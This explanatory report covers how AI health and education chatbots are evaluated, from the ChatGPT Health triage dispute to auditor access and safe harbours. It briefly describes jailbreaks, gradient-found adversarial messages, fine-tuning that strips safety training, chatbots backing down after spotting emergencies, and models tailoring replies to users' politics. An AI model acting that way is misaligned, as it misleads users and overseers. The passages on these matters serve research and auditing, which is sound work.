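The scale explains part of the gap. When the models could write freely, they typically told the symptom-only ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", and the two of the six tested models that also acted as judges often scored this advice as C, "within 24–48 hours". When the tested models had to choose a letter for the same patient message, they always chose D.

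Every free-text answer scored as a miss was a C, and many were reasonable first steps in a conversation. Across the 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report. But the models wrote a new reply for each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself and not only from how it was scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and now say the evidence does not support their earlier claim that natural conversation generally rescues performance. They have changed the paper's title to "not only model capability".

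The six models did badly on the symptom-only asthma case in every format. They recommended emergency care in four of 12 replies to the original message, and less often in the other formats. However, the physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for this patient.

The physicians who set the original answers agreed closely with one another, but they also co-wrote the study. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to judge the psychiatric cases in their own study, two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Some answers marked as chatbot errors may therefore be ones that doctors would disagree about.

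### What survives the dispute

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, even in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues did show that ChatGPT Health usually gave one asthma patient less urgent advice than their guidelines called for, and that its crisis banner was unreliable. Either finding would have been a good reason for OpenAI to investigate. The replication does not affect the banner finding, because the models it tested have no such banner.

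Fraile Navarro and colleagues have good evidence that changing the format can greatly alter a score. Their comparison is fair because they gave the same models the same cases in every format. But it covers only four emergencies, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. A buyer also can't conclude from it that ChatGPT Health was safe. On the plainest variants of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health got one out of four wrong, while the six models got eight out of 48 wrong. These are too few cases to establish whether the product was worse than the models.

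More realistic testing might not make chatbots look better. Riddle describes an Oxford study in which members of the public discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. Only 43% of participants then chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency department or staying at home. In one scenario, a participant who described "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to the emergency department, while another, who left out that phrase, was told to take aspirin and stay home. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their own tidy cases were, if anything, too easy, because patients may leave out important details. But a chatbot that can ask questions might discover what a patient has left out.

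### OpenAI's response and the relaunch

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT's real-world performance and didn't match how health conversations usually unfold. The replication supports this complaint, but it doesn't show that real conversations go well.

The company has since published more favourable results of its own. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed fewer warning signs or referrals to care than older models did, and fewer than other physicians who had written answers to the same questions. In July, an OpenAI executive said that the latest models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid unnecessary referrals 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available,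 moving deeper into consumer health*. That report does not say how many distinct emergencies the figure is based on, or whether the models chose from lettered options or answered in their own words, and a reader needs both facts to judge the 99%, as with the 52%.

The product has also changed. The version tested in January was a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people with access to that space had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the test covered the less popular route even at the time. OpenAI responded to this usage in July by making users' connected health information available in ordinary chats, which by then ran on newer models.

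No outside team appears to have published a retest of the relaunched product. The nearest evidence is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of its 50 replies to high-risk questions. That 8% rate is much better than 52% but still well short of 99% success. However, the benchmark used different questions and did not test the health product.

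A man in Florida is suing OpenAI over advice that he says delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. According to Fierce Healthcare, he wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators determine that it is safe. Neither study is nearly enough to establish whether it is safe.

### What a credible test would need

A credible test would let the chatbot hold a conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the chatbot can ask questions and every product receives the same information. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead uses an AI model to play the patient over several messages. It tested health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India this way and found that they correctly identified emergencies but then backed down, a failure that a single-message test could not detect. A script is easier to repeat, while a simulated patient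 can respond to unexpected questions but may not behave like a real one.

The tester should also run the same cases in more than one format and publish each result. If a product misses 17% of emergencies in one format and 50% in another, a buyer needs to see both figures. The scale should include a category for "today" if doctors would treat that advice differently from "within 48 hours". Clinicians who did not write the cases should decide the right answers, and the tester should report how often they disagreed.

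The test also needs many different emergencies. This table compares ways of collecting 64 replies, using the correlation of 0.62 from the four emergencies.

| Different cases | Replies to each | Independent replies they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | About 6 |
| 16 | 4 | About 22 |
| 32 | 2 | About 40 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 |

Thirty-two cases with two replies each would be a sensible compromise, because the second reply gives some idea of how consistent the product is. Proving that a product meets a strict pass mark would take more testing.

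Finally, other researchers must be able to repeat the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues deserve credit for releasing all their prompts and ChatGPT Health's replies. The Australian team could then rerun the original cases, which led it to correct its own first conclusion and challenge the 52%. Because OpenAI can now train its models on those cases, a retest should add new ones.

Mount Sinai says its team will keep testing updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Another team should also test them, using the actual product and writing its own emergency cases, because the original team could repeat its choices about which cases to include and what counts as a right answer.

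## Can a test separate the quality of the model from the design of the product?

A test of a finished product can find a bad answer without showing which part to fix. Suppose a twelve-year-old types "I can't do this any more" into the homework chatbot, and it replies with a hint about fractions. Several causes could produce that reply.

| Possible cause | Who can put it right | What would reveal it |
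|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise possible distress | The large developer, by further training | The reply improves when a tester puts another model into the same chatbot |
| The system prompt tells the model to discuss only schoolwork | The small company, by rewriting the prompt | The reply improves when a tester deletes that line |
| A filter deleted a better reply because it mentioned self-harm | Whoever supplies the filter | The better reply appears when the filter is off |
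| A "wellbeing check" exists but is off by default | The company or the school | The reply improves when the setting is on |
| The child really did mean the fractions | Perhaps nobody, though the chatbot could have asked | The reply changes when the child says more |

To the child, all five look the same. A school that knows only that the chatbot failed can stop using it, but won't know whom to ask for a fix or whether a rival chatbot that uses the same model would fail too.

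### Swapping one part at a time

The cleanest way to find out whether a result comes from the model or the product design is to change one and keep the other constant. A tester puts several models into one product without changing its instructions, filters or interface, and then tries each model with several designs. These combinations form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each design. The tester uses the same test conversations and scorers for every cell.

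Here is the smallest possible grid, with invented results. The homework chatbot now uses Model A, and Model B is newer. The plain chat passes a pupil's messages straight to the model, while the tutor adds the company's instructions to give hints first. Each score is the percentage of conversations that a panel of maths teachers judged to be good tutoring.

| | Plain chat | Tutor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
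| Model A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| Average | 65% | 77% | |

On average, changing from Model A to Model B adds 2 points, which is the model effect. Changing from plain chat to the tutor adds 12, which is the design effect. But Model B is 10 points better than Model A in the plain chat and 6 points worse in the tutor. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two gaps:

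(74 − 80) − (70 − 60) = −16 points

A reversal like this could easily happen. The company wrote the tutor's instructions while using Model A and adjusted them until Model A behaved well. Model B might take "never give the answer" so literally that it refuses to confirm a child's correct answer.

### Why one score for a model can mislead

A league table based on these averages would put Model B first, by 72 to 70, but the homework company's tutor would get worse if the company switched to Model B.

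The league table also depends on which designs the tester happened to include. If a share *w* of the designs are plain chats and the rest are tutors, Model B's lead is

10*w* − 6(1 − *w*) = 16*w* − 6

This is positive only when *w* is above 37.5%. A tester who tried one plain chat and two such tutors would rank Model A first, although neither model had changed.

There is also no single way to divide the credit for an improvement between the model and the design, because the split depends on which one is changed first. Going from Model A in a plain chat to Model B in the tutor raises the score from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 points. If the company changes the model first, the model seems to add 10 points and the design 4. If it changes the design first, the design seems to add 20 points and the model to take away 6.

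An interaction doesn't always change which model is better. If Model B scored 85% in the tutor, its lead would shrink from 10 points to 5, but it would still be the better choice for both designs. If it scored 90%, there would be no interaction, and a single model score would work for these two designs.

Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of testing. With 100 independent conversations in each cell of the invented grid, the margin of error is about 9 points for the average model effect and about 18 for the interaction. The 16-point interaction could therefore be due to chance. Halving the margin would take 400 conversations per cell, or 1,600 in all. A tester also usually needs the company's help to make the swaps.

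No published study seems to have run a full grid on a product for children or patients, but a few medical studies come close. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), seven medical professionals compared answers from plain models with answers from models that first looked up reference material. Their preference between the two versions differed significantly from model to model, which suggests an interaction between the model and the lookup step. Preference is weaker evidence than a count of errors because people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

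In the asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran in two formats, a tester would have seen a huge difference between the models when they had to choose a lettered answer and none when they could answer freely.

### One model, two maths tutors

The best experiment on design kept the model the same and changed the product around it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, one group practised maths with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

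Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compares the results with those of the group that had no AI.

| | Practice, with the tool | Later, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the harm avoided |

Both tools used the same model, so the difference between them must come from the design. A tester who looked only at the practice sessions would have recommended both. The students would not have corrected the tester's mistake. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed.

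The later results give a school good reason to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but much less reason to prefer it to a textbook, because avoiding harm is not the same as teaching.

GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in at least two ways, the hints and the teachers' input, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. This affects how far the result applies to newer models. PsyPost says students copied GPT Base's flawed answers without understanding the material. If the teachers' input helped mainly by preventing wrong answers, it would matter less with a current model, which makes far fewer mistakes in school maths. But if the hints helped mainly by making students do the work, they would still matter as much, since a correct answer is just as easy to copy.

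GPT-4 was released in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. An October 2026 paper on primary maths teaching, *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, still cites the Turkish result as its evidence that unrestricted access can harm learning.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a May 2026 meta-analysis that combined many studies of university students, offers indirect evidence. It found no significant difference in learning between model versions, although GPT-4 beats its predecessor on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests that the teaching tasks rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their students, subjects and tests, which could have hidden a real difference between models.

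*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring published in March 2026, goes further and suggests that the educational value of AI may depend less on the model than on the teaching design, the rules and the setting. In the study, the AI could not supply answers and had to prompt students to think about their strategy. However, a study would need to vary both the model and the design to establish that the model matters less.

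### Accurate models, inaccurate users

In medicine, people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford study that Riddle described, tested models alone and with 1,298 members of the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

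People therefore succeeded little more than a third as often as the models did. This can happen without any single step going disastrously wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that users pass on the important facts 60% of the time and draw the right conclusion from 60% of the good answers they get. Their success rate would be 0.949 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 34%.

The users are not solely to blame. Doctors don't expect patients to arrive with a complete, well-organised case, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study showing how much this achieves. In 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A product could likewise ask about the headache's onset before it suggests aspirin. The company that designs the product can add those questions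 even if it can't retrain the model.

But questions help only if the model can use the answers. *Hx2Dx* (2026) distinguishes a model that never elicits the crucial finding from one that elicits it but misinterprets it. An instruction to ask more questions might fix the first problem, but the second probably needs a better model. This distinction would help a tester decide whether to complain to the small company or the large developer.

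Companies have since replaced the models in the Oxford study, and no repeat with real people and newer models seems to be available. The closest substitute, *MedRoundsQA* (2026), used simulated patients and found that accuracy fell when models had to gather the details of a case over several messages. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians using the same interface got 48% right, compared with 27% for the models, and took 40% fewer turns. The interface therefore can't fully explain the models' poor results. The study tests how well models interview patients more than how they affect real people, who may misread good advice.

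### The AI in Google Search

Google makes both the model and the product, so it can't blame a supplier. The Next Web reports that AI Mode runs on the same Gemini models that Google restricts by age in other products. It is therefore unclear how much the product's design contributed to the Youth AI Safety Institute's Unacceptable rating.

In Google Search, AI Overview writes a fresh summary for each search, while AI Mode carries over what the user typed earlier. In one test, the Youth AI Safety Institute searched for extreme weight-loss tips and then asked about a red mark on the knuckles, which can be a sign of repeated purging. AI Overview listed skin conditions such as eczema, but AI Mode connected the question to the earlier searches and urged emergency care.

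| Test | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or medical referral for signs of psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| The same for eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| The same for substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Rejects questions about events that never happened | About 50% | About 80% |
| Avoids social stereotypes (score out of 5) | 2.02 | 1.45 |

Where AI Mode does better, the Institute attributes the difference to "a design choice, not a technical limitation". Memory probably explains the knuckle example. But the assessment doesn't show that both features use the same model, and Google might use a smaller, cheaper one for summaries that appear on most searches. An outside tester could check part of this without Google's help by giving AI Mode each message in a new session. If AI Mode then lost its advantage, memory would be the likely explanation. AI Mode did worse on stereotypes, so replacing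 AI Overview with it wouldn't fix everything.

The Institute also attributes the gap between Google Search and the separate Gemini chatbot to design. It rates Gemini High, one level better than Search. Parents have to switch Gemini on for a child under 13, schools can block it, and it hands users over to human support after they disclose a crisis. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) reports that, according to Torney, who leads the testing, some Gemini apps push back when a child asks them to do homework. AI Mode, by contrast, completed all 180 assignments it received.

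These contrasts are good evidence that the products differ. They aren't a swap experiment, because the Institute tested the chatbot separately, months earlier in the case of the schools version, and the underlying models may have changed between tests.

Part of the verdict clearly comes from the design. Nobody can turn off AI Overview or AI Mode and keep ordinary Google Search, and Common Sense Media gives more weight to features that a family can't avoid. If Google added an off switch without changing any replies, it could reasonably expect a better rating for putting people first. The overall rating might not change, because under the Institute's table a severe harm is Unacceptable even when infrequent.

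Google disputes the findings about the replies. It told Klein that it could not replicate many of them and that the Institute had used "ambiguous and contrived queries". eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) adds that the tests did not measure how often children encounter harmful replies. Both objections have some merit, but neither affects the finding that the switch is missing, which any parent can confirm. eWeek also notes that pupils can still receive AI Overviews when their school blocks Gemini and enforces SafeSearch, the filter for explicit content.

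### Schools try to take the AI out

Schools' inability to turn off the AI features in Google Search became a public dispute in November 2026. Google announced that it would turn off both Gemini and Search by default for schools and let administrators turn on what they wanted. But from January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026), a school that wants Search will have to accept AI Overview and AI Mode with it. A school can still switch off the separate Gemini chatbot.

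Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". In NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), former Google employee Tracy Pizzo suggested a legal motive for not letting schools turn off AI in Search. Publishers had sued Google, arguing that AI Overviews was a separate product from Search, and Pizzo said a judge dismissed the cases after deciding that the two were one integrated product. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts told NPR that they weren't entirely convinced by this explanation but didn't rule it out, and Google did not answer NPR's questions about it.

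Schools have since changed the product themselves. Los Angeles disabled AI Overview on its devices in mid-November, probably with another company's software, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Fairfax County, Virginia, reportedly built a plug-in to remove the summaries. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate, and parents from eight states sued for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products (Education Week, *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools*, 2026).

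On a school laptop, a pupil in Los Angeles now uses a different product from the one the Institute tested, even though the district hasn't changed Google's model. The Institute's results for AI Overview no longer apply to that laptop, but they still apply to the pupil's phone at home.

Google also plans to change the design by making Guided Learning, a mode that takes students through problems step by step, the default in Search for schools. The mode resembles GPT Tutor, so the Turkish experiment gives some reason for optimism. But Torney reports that students can easily switch out of Guided Learning in the schools version of Gemini, which will write a full essay if asked. Hints may protect learning less when students can skip them. Someone will need to test the new version with students who know how to turn Guided Learning off.

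### Test products, models or both?

One view is that evaluators should test only finished products, because people use products rather than bare models. The Turkish and Oxford studies support this, because model scores alone would not have predicted the harm GPT Base caused or how often people would reach the wrong conclusion.

Even accurate tests of each part may not predict how the whole product behaves. Suppose a model misses 10% of crisis messages, and a separate filter misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the product will miss only 2%. But if both fail on the same slang, the product could miss as many as 10%. Evaluators have to test the two together to find the actual rate.

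The opposing view is that evaluators should test models too, because one flaw can spread to every product built on the model. If 200 school products use the same model, one test of that model might reveal a weakness that would otherwise take 200 separate tests to trace. The results might also reach the only company able to retrain the model.

Several models may share some flaws. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) took mistakes from medical conversations and tried to reproduce them in two test models. It reproduced 74% of the mistakes in patient safety and triage (1,275 of 1,721), but only 18% of the wrong final diagnoses (16 of 89). These figures overstate how readily flaws recur, because when both models handled a scenario correctly, the software wrote a harder version and tried again.

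People who build model tests don't always want buyers to rely on the results. *MedPI* (2026) presents a benchmark of simulated medical consultations to help developers and regulators find weaknesses, and states that it is not a basis for endorsing a model for clinical use. Common Sense Media insists on testing what children experience, but it runs extra tests on general-purpose chatbots for qualities such as truthfulness and resistance to unexpected prompts.

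A company can use a model test to find problems before it builds anything, and buyers can use one to learn of problems that may affect a whole family of products. A school or clinic should base its decision to adopt a particular product on a test of that product. If evaluators can run only one kind of test, they should test the product, since that will catch a harmful reply whether it came from the model or the product's design, provided the test conversations cover it.

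A tester can investigate a product's failures without running a full grid. The tester repeats the failed conversations with one part changed, such as the model or a line of the system prompt, and must also repeat them on the unchanged product. Suppose 40 conversations failed, but each would fail only half the time if repeated. About 20 will then pass on the second attempt even with nothing changed, and a tester who tried only the new model would wrongly credit it with all 20.

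### Who should fix a fault?

The company that caused a fault isn't always the only one that can fix it. If the model overlooks a child's distress, the large developer can improve its training, which helps every product that adopts the improved model. The small company can add an instruction or a filter within days, and it knows its users are twelve years old, which the developer may not know.

The product maker should therefore answer to the school for how the whole chatbot behaves, because it chose the model and could have tested the combination before selling it. The model maker should answer for weaknesses that persist across many sensible designs, and it should tell its customers about the ones it knows of. Without that information, a small company could spend months writing instructions to correct a fault that only retraining can remove.

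A contract can spare a school from proving which part of a product failed. The terms that Microsoft accepted from the American Federation of Teachers, a union, include a ban on chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. Keierleber reports that schools can end the agreement and seek damages if a company breaks the terms. A school using them would need to show that the chatbot encouraged attachment, but not whether the model or the system prompt was the reason.

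### What a buyer can conclude

Different results justify different conclusions, and some common ones go too far.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A product fails | Avoid this version with these settings | Every product on the same model is unsafe |
| A model does well alone | It has the ability the test measured | People using it will do well |
| Two designs on one model differ | Design matters for this model | The better design will suit the next model |
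| Two models in one design differ | The better model suits this design | It is the better model for every product |
| The same failure appears in several designs on one model | The model is a likely cause, so check other products that use it | No design could prevent the failure |
| A large grid shows little interaction | One model score is a fair guide for designs like these | The score applies to very different designs |

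Comparisons of rival chatbots are especially easy to misread. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers to 222 patient questions and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. A patient choosing between the two as tested could reasonably prefer Claude, but a company choosing a model for its own medical product learns less from these results, because the instructions and reference material it adds might narrow or reverse the gap.

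The same uncertainty applies to a chat app and the model developers can rent. Studies that put the same questions to both are hard to find, and a crisis banner like the one in ChatGPT Health exists only in the app. The homework chatbot may lack a famous app's safeguards even though both use the same model. A school can ask the small company which safeguards it added and have a tester check them in the chatbot itself.

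## What access does an outside evaluator need?

An evaluator needs only a pupil's account to find out whether the homework chatbot tells a distressed child where to get help. Finding out why it failed, how often it fails in real use, or whether the company already knew requires things that only the company can provide. The evaluator needs to ask for enough access to support the claim, but the company has a good reason to refuse a request for everything.

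### Matching the access to the claim

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How the product typically replies to an adult | What a child or patient meets; how often harm occurs |
| Child or patient account with protections on | What those users meet, including alerts and banners | What happens to a child who gives a false age; why a protection failed |
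| Developer access, which lets a program send the messages | Failure rates across thousands of test messages | How the finished product behaves, with its own filters, memory and screen |
| System prompt and filter settings | Which layer of the product caused a fault | Why the model itself misread a message |
| Usage records | How often harmful replies reach real users | What happened to those users afterwards |
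| White-box access | Causes inside the model, and abilities that safety training hides | Whether the finished product is safe; how the company behaves |
| Internal documents and interviews | What the company knew and who made the decisions | Whether the product does what the documents describe |

Deeper technical access is not always more useful. The Mount Sinai team could test ChatGPT Health's crisis banner using an ordinary account, whereas the Australian team could not test it using developer access to other models.

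A tester who has only a user account often can't tell which part of a product caused a fault. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that when a chatbot refuses to answer, outsiders struggle to tell whether a filter caught the message, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply. Reading the system prompt and filter settings would narrow down the cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded nine large AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found that only Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their apps. Those published prompts would not help with the homework chatbot, because the small company wrote its own system prompt. The tester has to ask that company for it.

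Usage records matter because a failure rate in a test is not the rate of harm in real life. The number of mishandled crises in a month is

*N* × *f* × *m*

where *N* is the number of conversations, *f* is the share that contain a crisis message, and *m* is the share of those that the chatbot mishandles. In an invented month with 1 million conversations, if *f* is one in 2,000 and *m* is 30%, the chatbot mishandles 150 crises. A tester with a few accounts can estimate *m*, but only the company's records contain *f*. Likewise, only Google holds the records that would show how often its search features give children harmful replies.

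Even perfect records would leave gaps. A child who typed a false birth year would appear as an adult, and the records would not show that a child stopped eating after a conversation unless the child told the chatbot.

### The argument against black-box audits

In January 2024, outside audits of leading models mostly relied on black-box access, meaning auditors could only send messages and read the replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors should also have white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, with the freedom to train it further. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

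One argument for giving evaluators the model's weights is that nobody can try every possible message. A black-box tester has to guess which ones will cause trouble. With the weights, a program can calculate which small changes to a message push the model towards a harmful reply, make those changes, and repeat. Some of the messages it finds look like gibberish, so a human tester would probably never have tried them.

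White-box access can also provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears that a model changes its replies to suit its users' politics. A black-box auditor could compare its replies to self-described conservatives and liberals, but even a thousand fair replies would not guarantee that the next one would be fair. If a white-box auditor looked inside the model and could find no trace of which label the user had given, that would be stronger evidence, because the model could hardly adjust its replies to a label it does not represent internally.

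Language models' explanations of their decisions are unreliable, because they often don't match how the models reached those decisions. Evaluators can uncover other problems by training a model further. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, which suggests that the safety training hid dangerous abilities without removing them.

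Casper and colleagues survey techniques but don't compare how many faults black-box and white-box audits find in the same product, so their paper doesn't show how much a black-box audit of the homework chatbot would miss. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access.

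*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two papers are compatible. A school deciding whether to buy a chatbot should first want its replies tested, and an analysis of the weights would not reveal that the parental alerts are off by default. White-box access becomes important when a company claims that its model can't do something, or when someone needs to know what causes a failure that persists across many products.

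Outside testers have received only some of the access they need. The Future of Life Institute asked developers about the deepest access they had given testers before releasing their latest models. OpenAI and Meta provided versions without the usual safety training or filters, and Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters. None of the three reported letting testers retrain a model or examine its internal activity.

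### Four levels of assurance

An audit that finds no serious problem is more reassuring if the auditors had a year and full access than if they had three weeks and a few accounts. To make this difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI companies.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
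| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Developer access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between policy and practice; undisclosed systems; abilities that are hard to draw out |
| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of models; samples of training and test records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; long-running concealment |
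| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

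At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. At level 3, they assume that the company might cut corners, and at level 4, that it might cheat with great skill and resources. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

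Current practice seems closest to level 1. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks.

The levels suit the homework chatbot less well. If testing can add at most $3 per pupil to the chatbot's cost, a $300,000 audit makes sense only if it has at least 100,000 pupils. The small company also has no secret training runs for an auditor to uncover. It would be cheaper for the large developer to pay for one deep audit of the model and share the results with all its customers. The chatbot's evaluator would then need only pupil accounts, the system prompt, the filter settings and some usage data.

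### Testing without the company's help

The Youth AI Safety Institute is guaranteed no more access than a family has. According to Common Sense Media, the institute finishes an assessment even if the company ignores its request for information. It shares its findings with the company before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't approve or edit the report. If the company changes the product in the meantime, the institute notes the change in the report.

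A great advantage of testing without a company's permission is that the company can't prevent a bad rating by staying silent. But testers without inside information can misread what they see. For example, the testers didn't know about the three-hour delay before parental alerts start working in ChatGPT for Teens, and their assessment of Google Search left open whether its two AI features use the same model. Each company could have cleared this up with one sentence before testing.

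Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This would be fair to a large company that refused to show the test results behind an advertised safety claim, but it could be unfair to a four-person start-up that missed an email. For a small company, an evaluator could instead mark the claim as unverified and state that the company did not reply. A school could then ask the company for the evidence.

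### When the terms of service forbid testing

A tester who poses as a suicidal thirteen-year-old may be breaking the product's rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. The terms were meant to deter misuse, but companies had also suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers feared lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues also reported that others delayed their work or chose less sensitive topics, but they based this on informal discussions among themselves and their peers, so nobody knows how much research the companies' rules have prevented.

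The paper proposes that companies offer two protections to people who test their products in good faith and follow the companies' rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher asking about self-harm methods looks much like a person in danger or someone with bad intentions. The paper suggests that trusted universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

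More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered it comprehensively. People who look for security holes in ordinary software had more legal protection, because the US Department of Justice had announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. It was unclear whether that policy covered people who test whether a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions, since a chatbot that does so may have no security hole.

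In January 2026, HackerOne, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of how a model behaves and attempts to get around its safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company can't withdraw the protection afterwards or decide alone what counts as good faith.

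But the scheme is voluntary, and adopting it doesn't change which of a company's products outsiders may test. A company could display the badge and still exclude its app for children from testing. The commitments CyberScoop describes are also legal, and don't include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal that HackerOne lists among the recommendations behind its safe harbour, calls for a robust system through which third parties can disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. For example, if someone testing the homework chatbot discovers that the rented model overlooks a common way in which children express distress, the small company needs to know, but so do the large developer and every other company that uses the model. A tester who can report only to the small company has to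 rely on it to tell the others.

Several companies now pay for reports, mostly of other kinds of flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hijacked AI agents and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to break its rules, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix, so a missed crisis message might qualify.

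The Future of Life Institute describes similar limits elsewhere. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but participants in its private programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish, provided they give notice. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour. These programmes may well uncover attackers' methods, but few reward anyone for showing that a product fails an ordinary child.

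### Is the tested version the one on sale?

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. A different version of the model had ranked well on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had been customised by Meta for conversation.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked below rivals that were months old when LMArena tested it, according to Neowin. AiNews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models that beat it.

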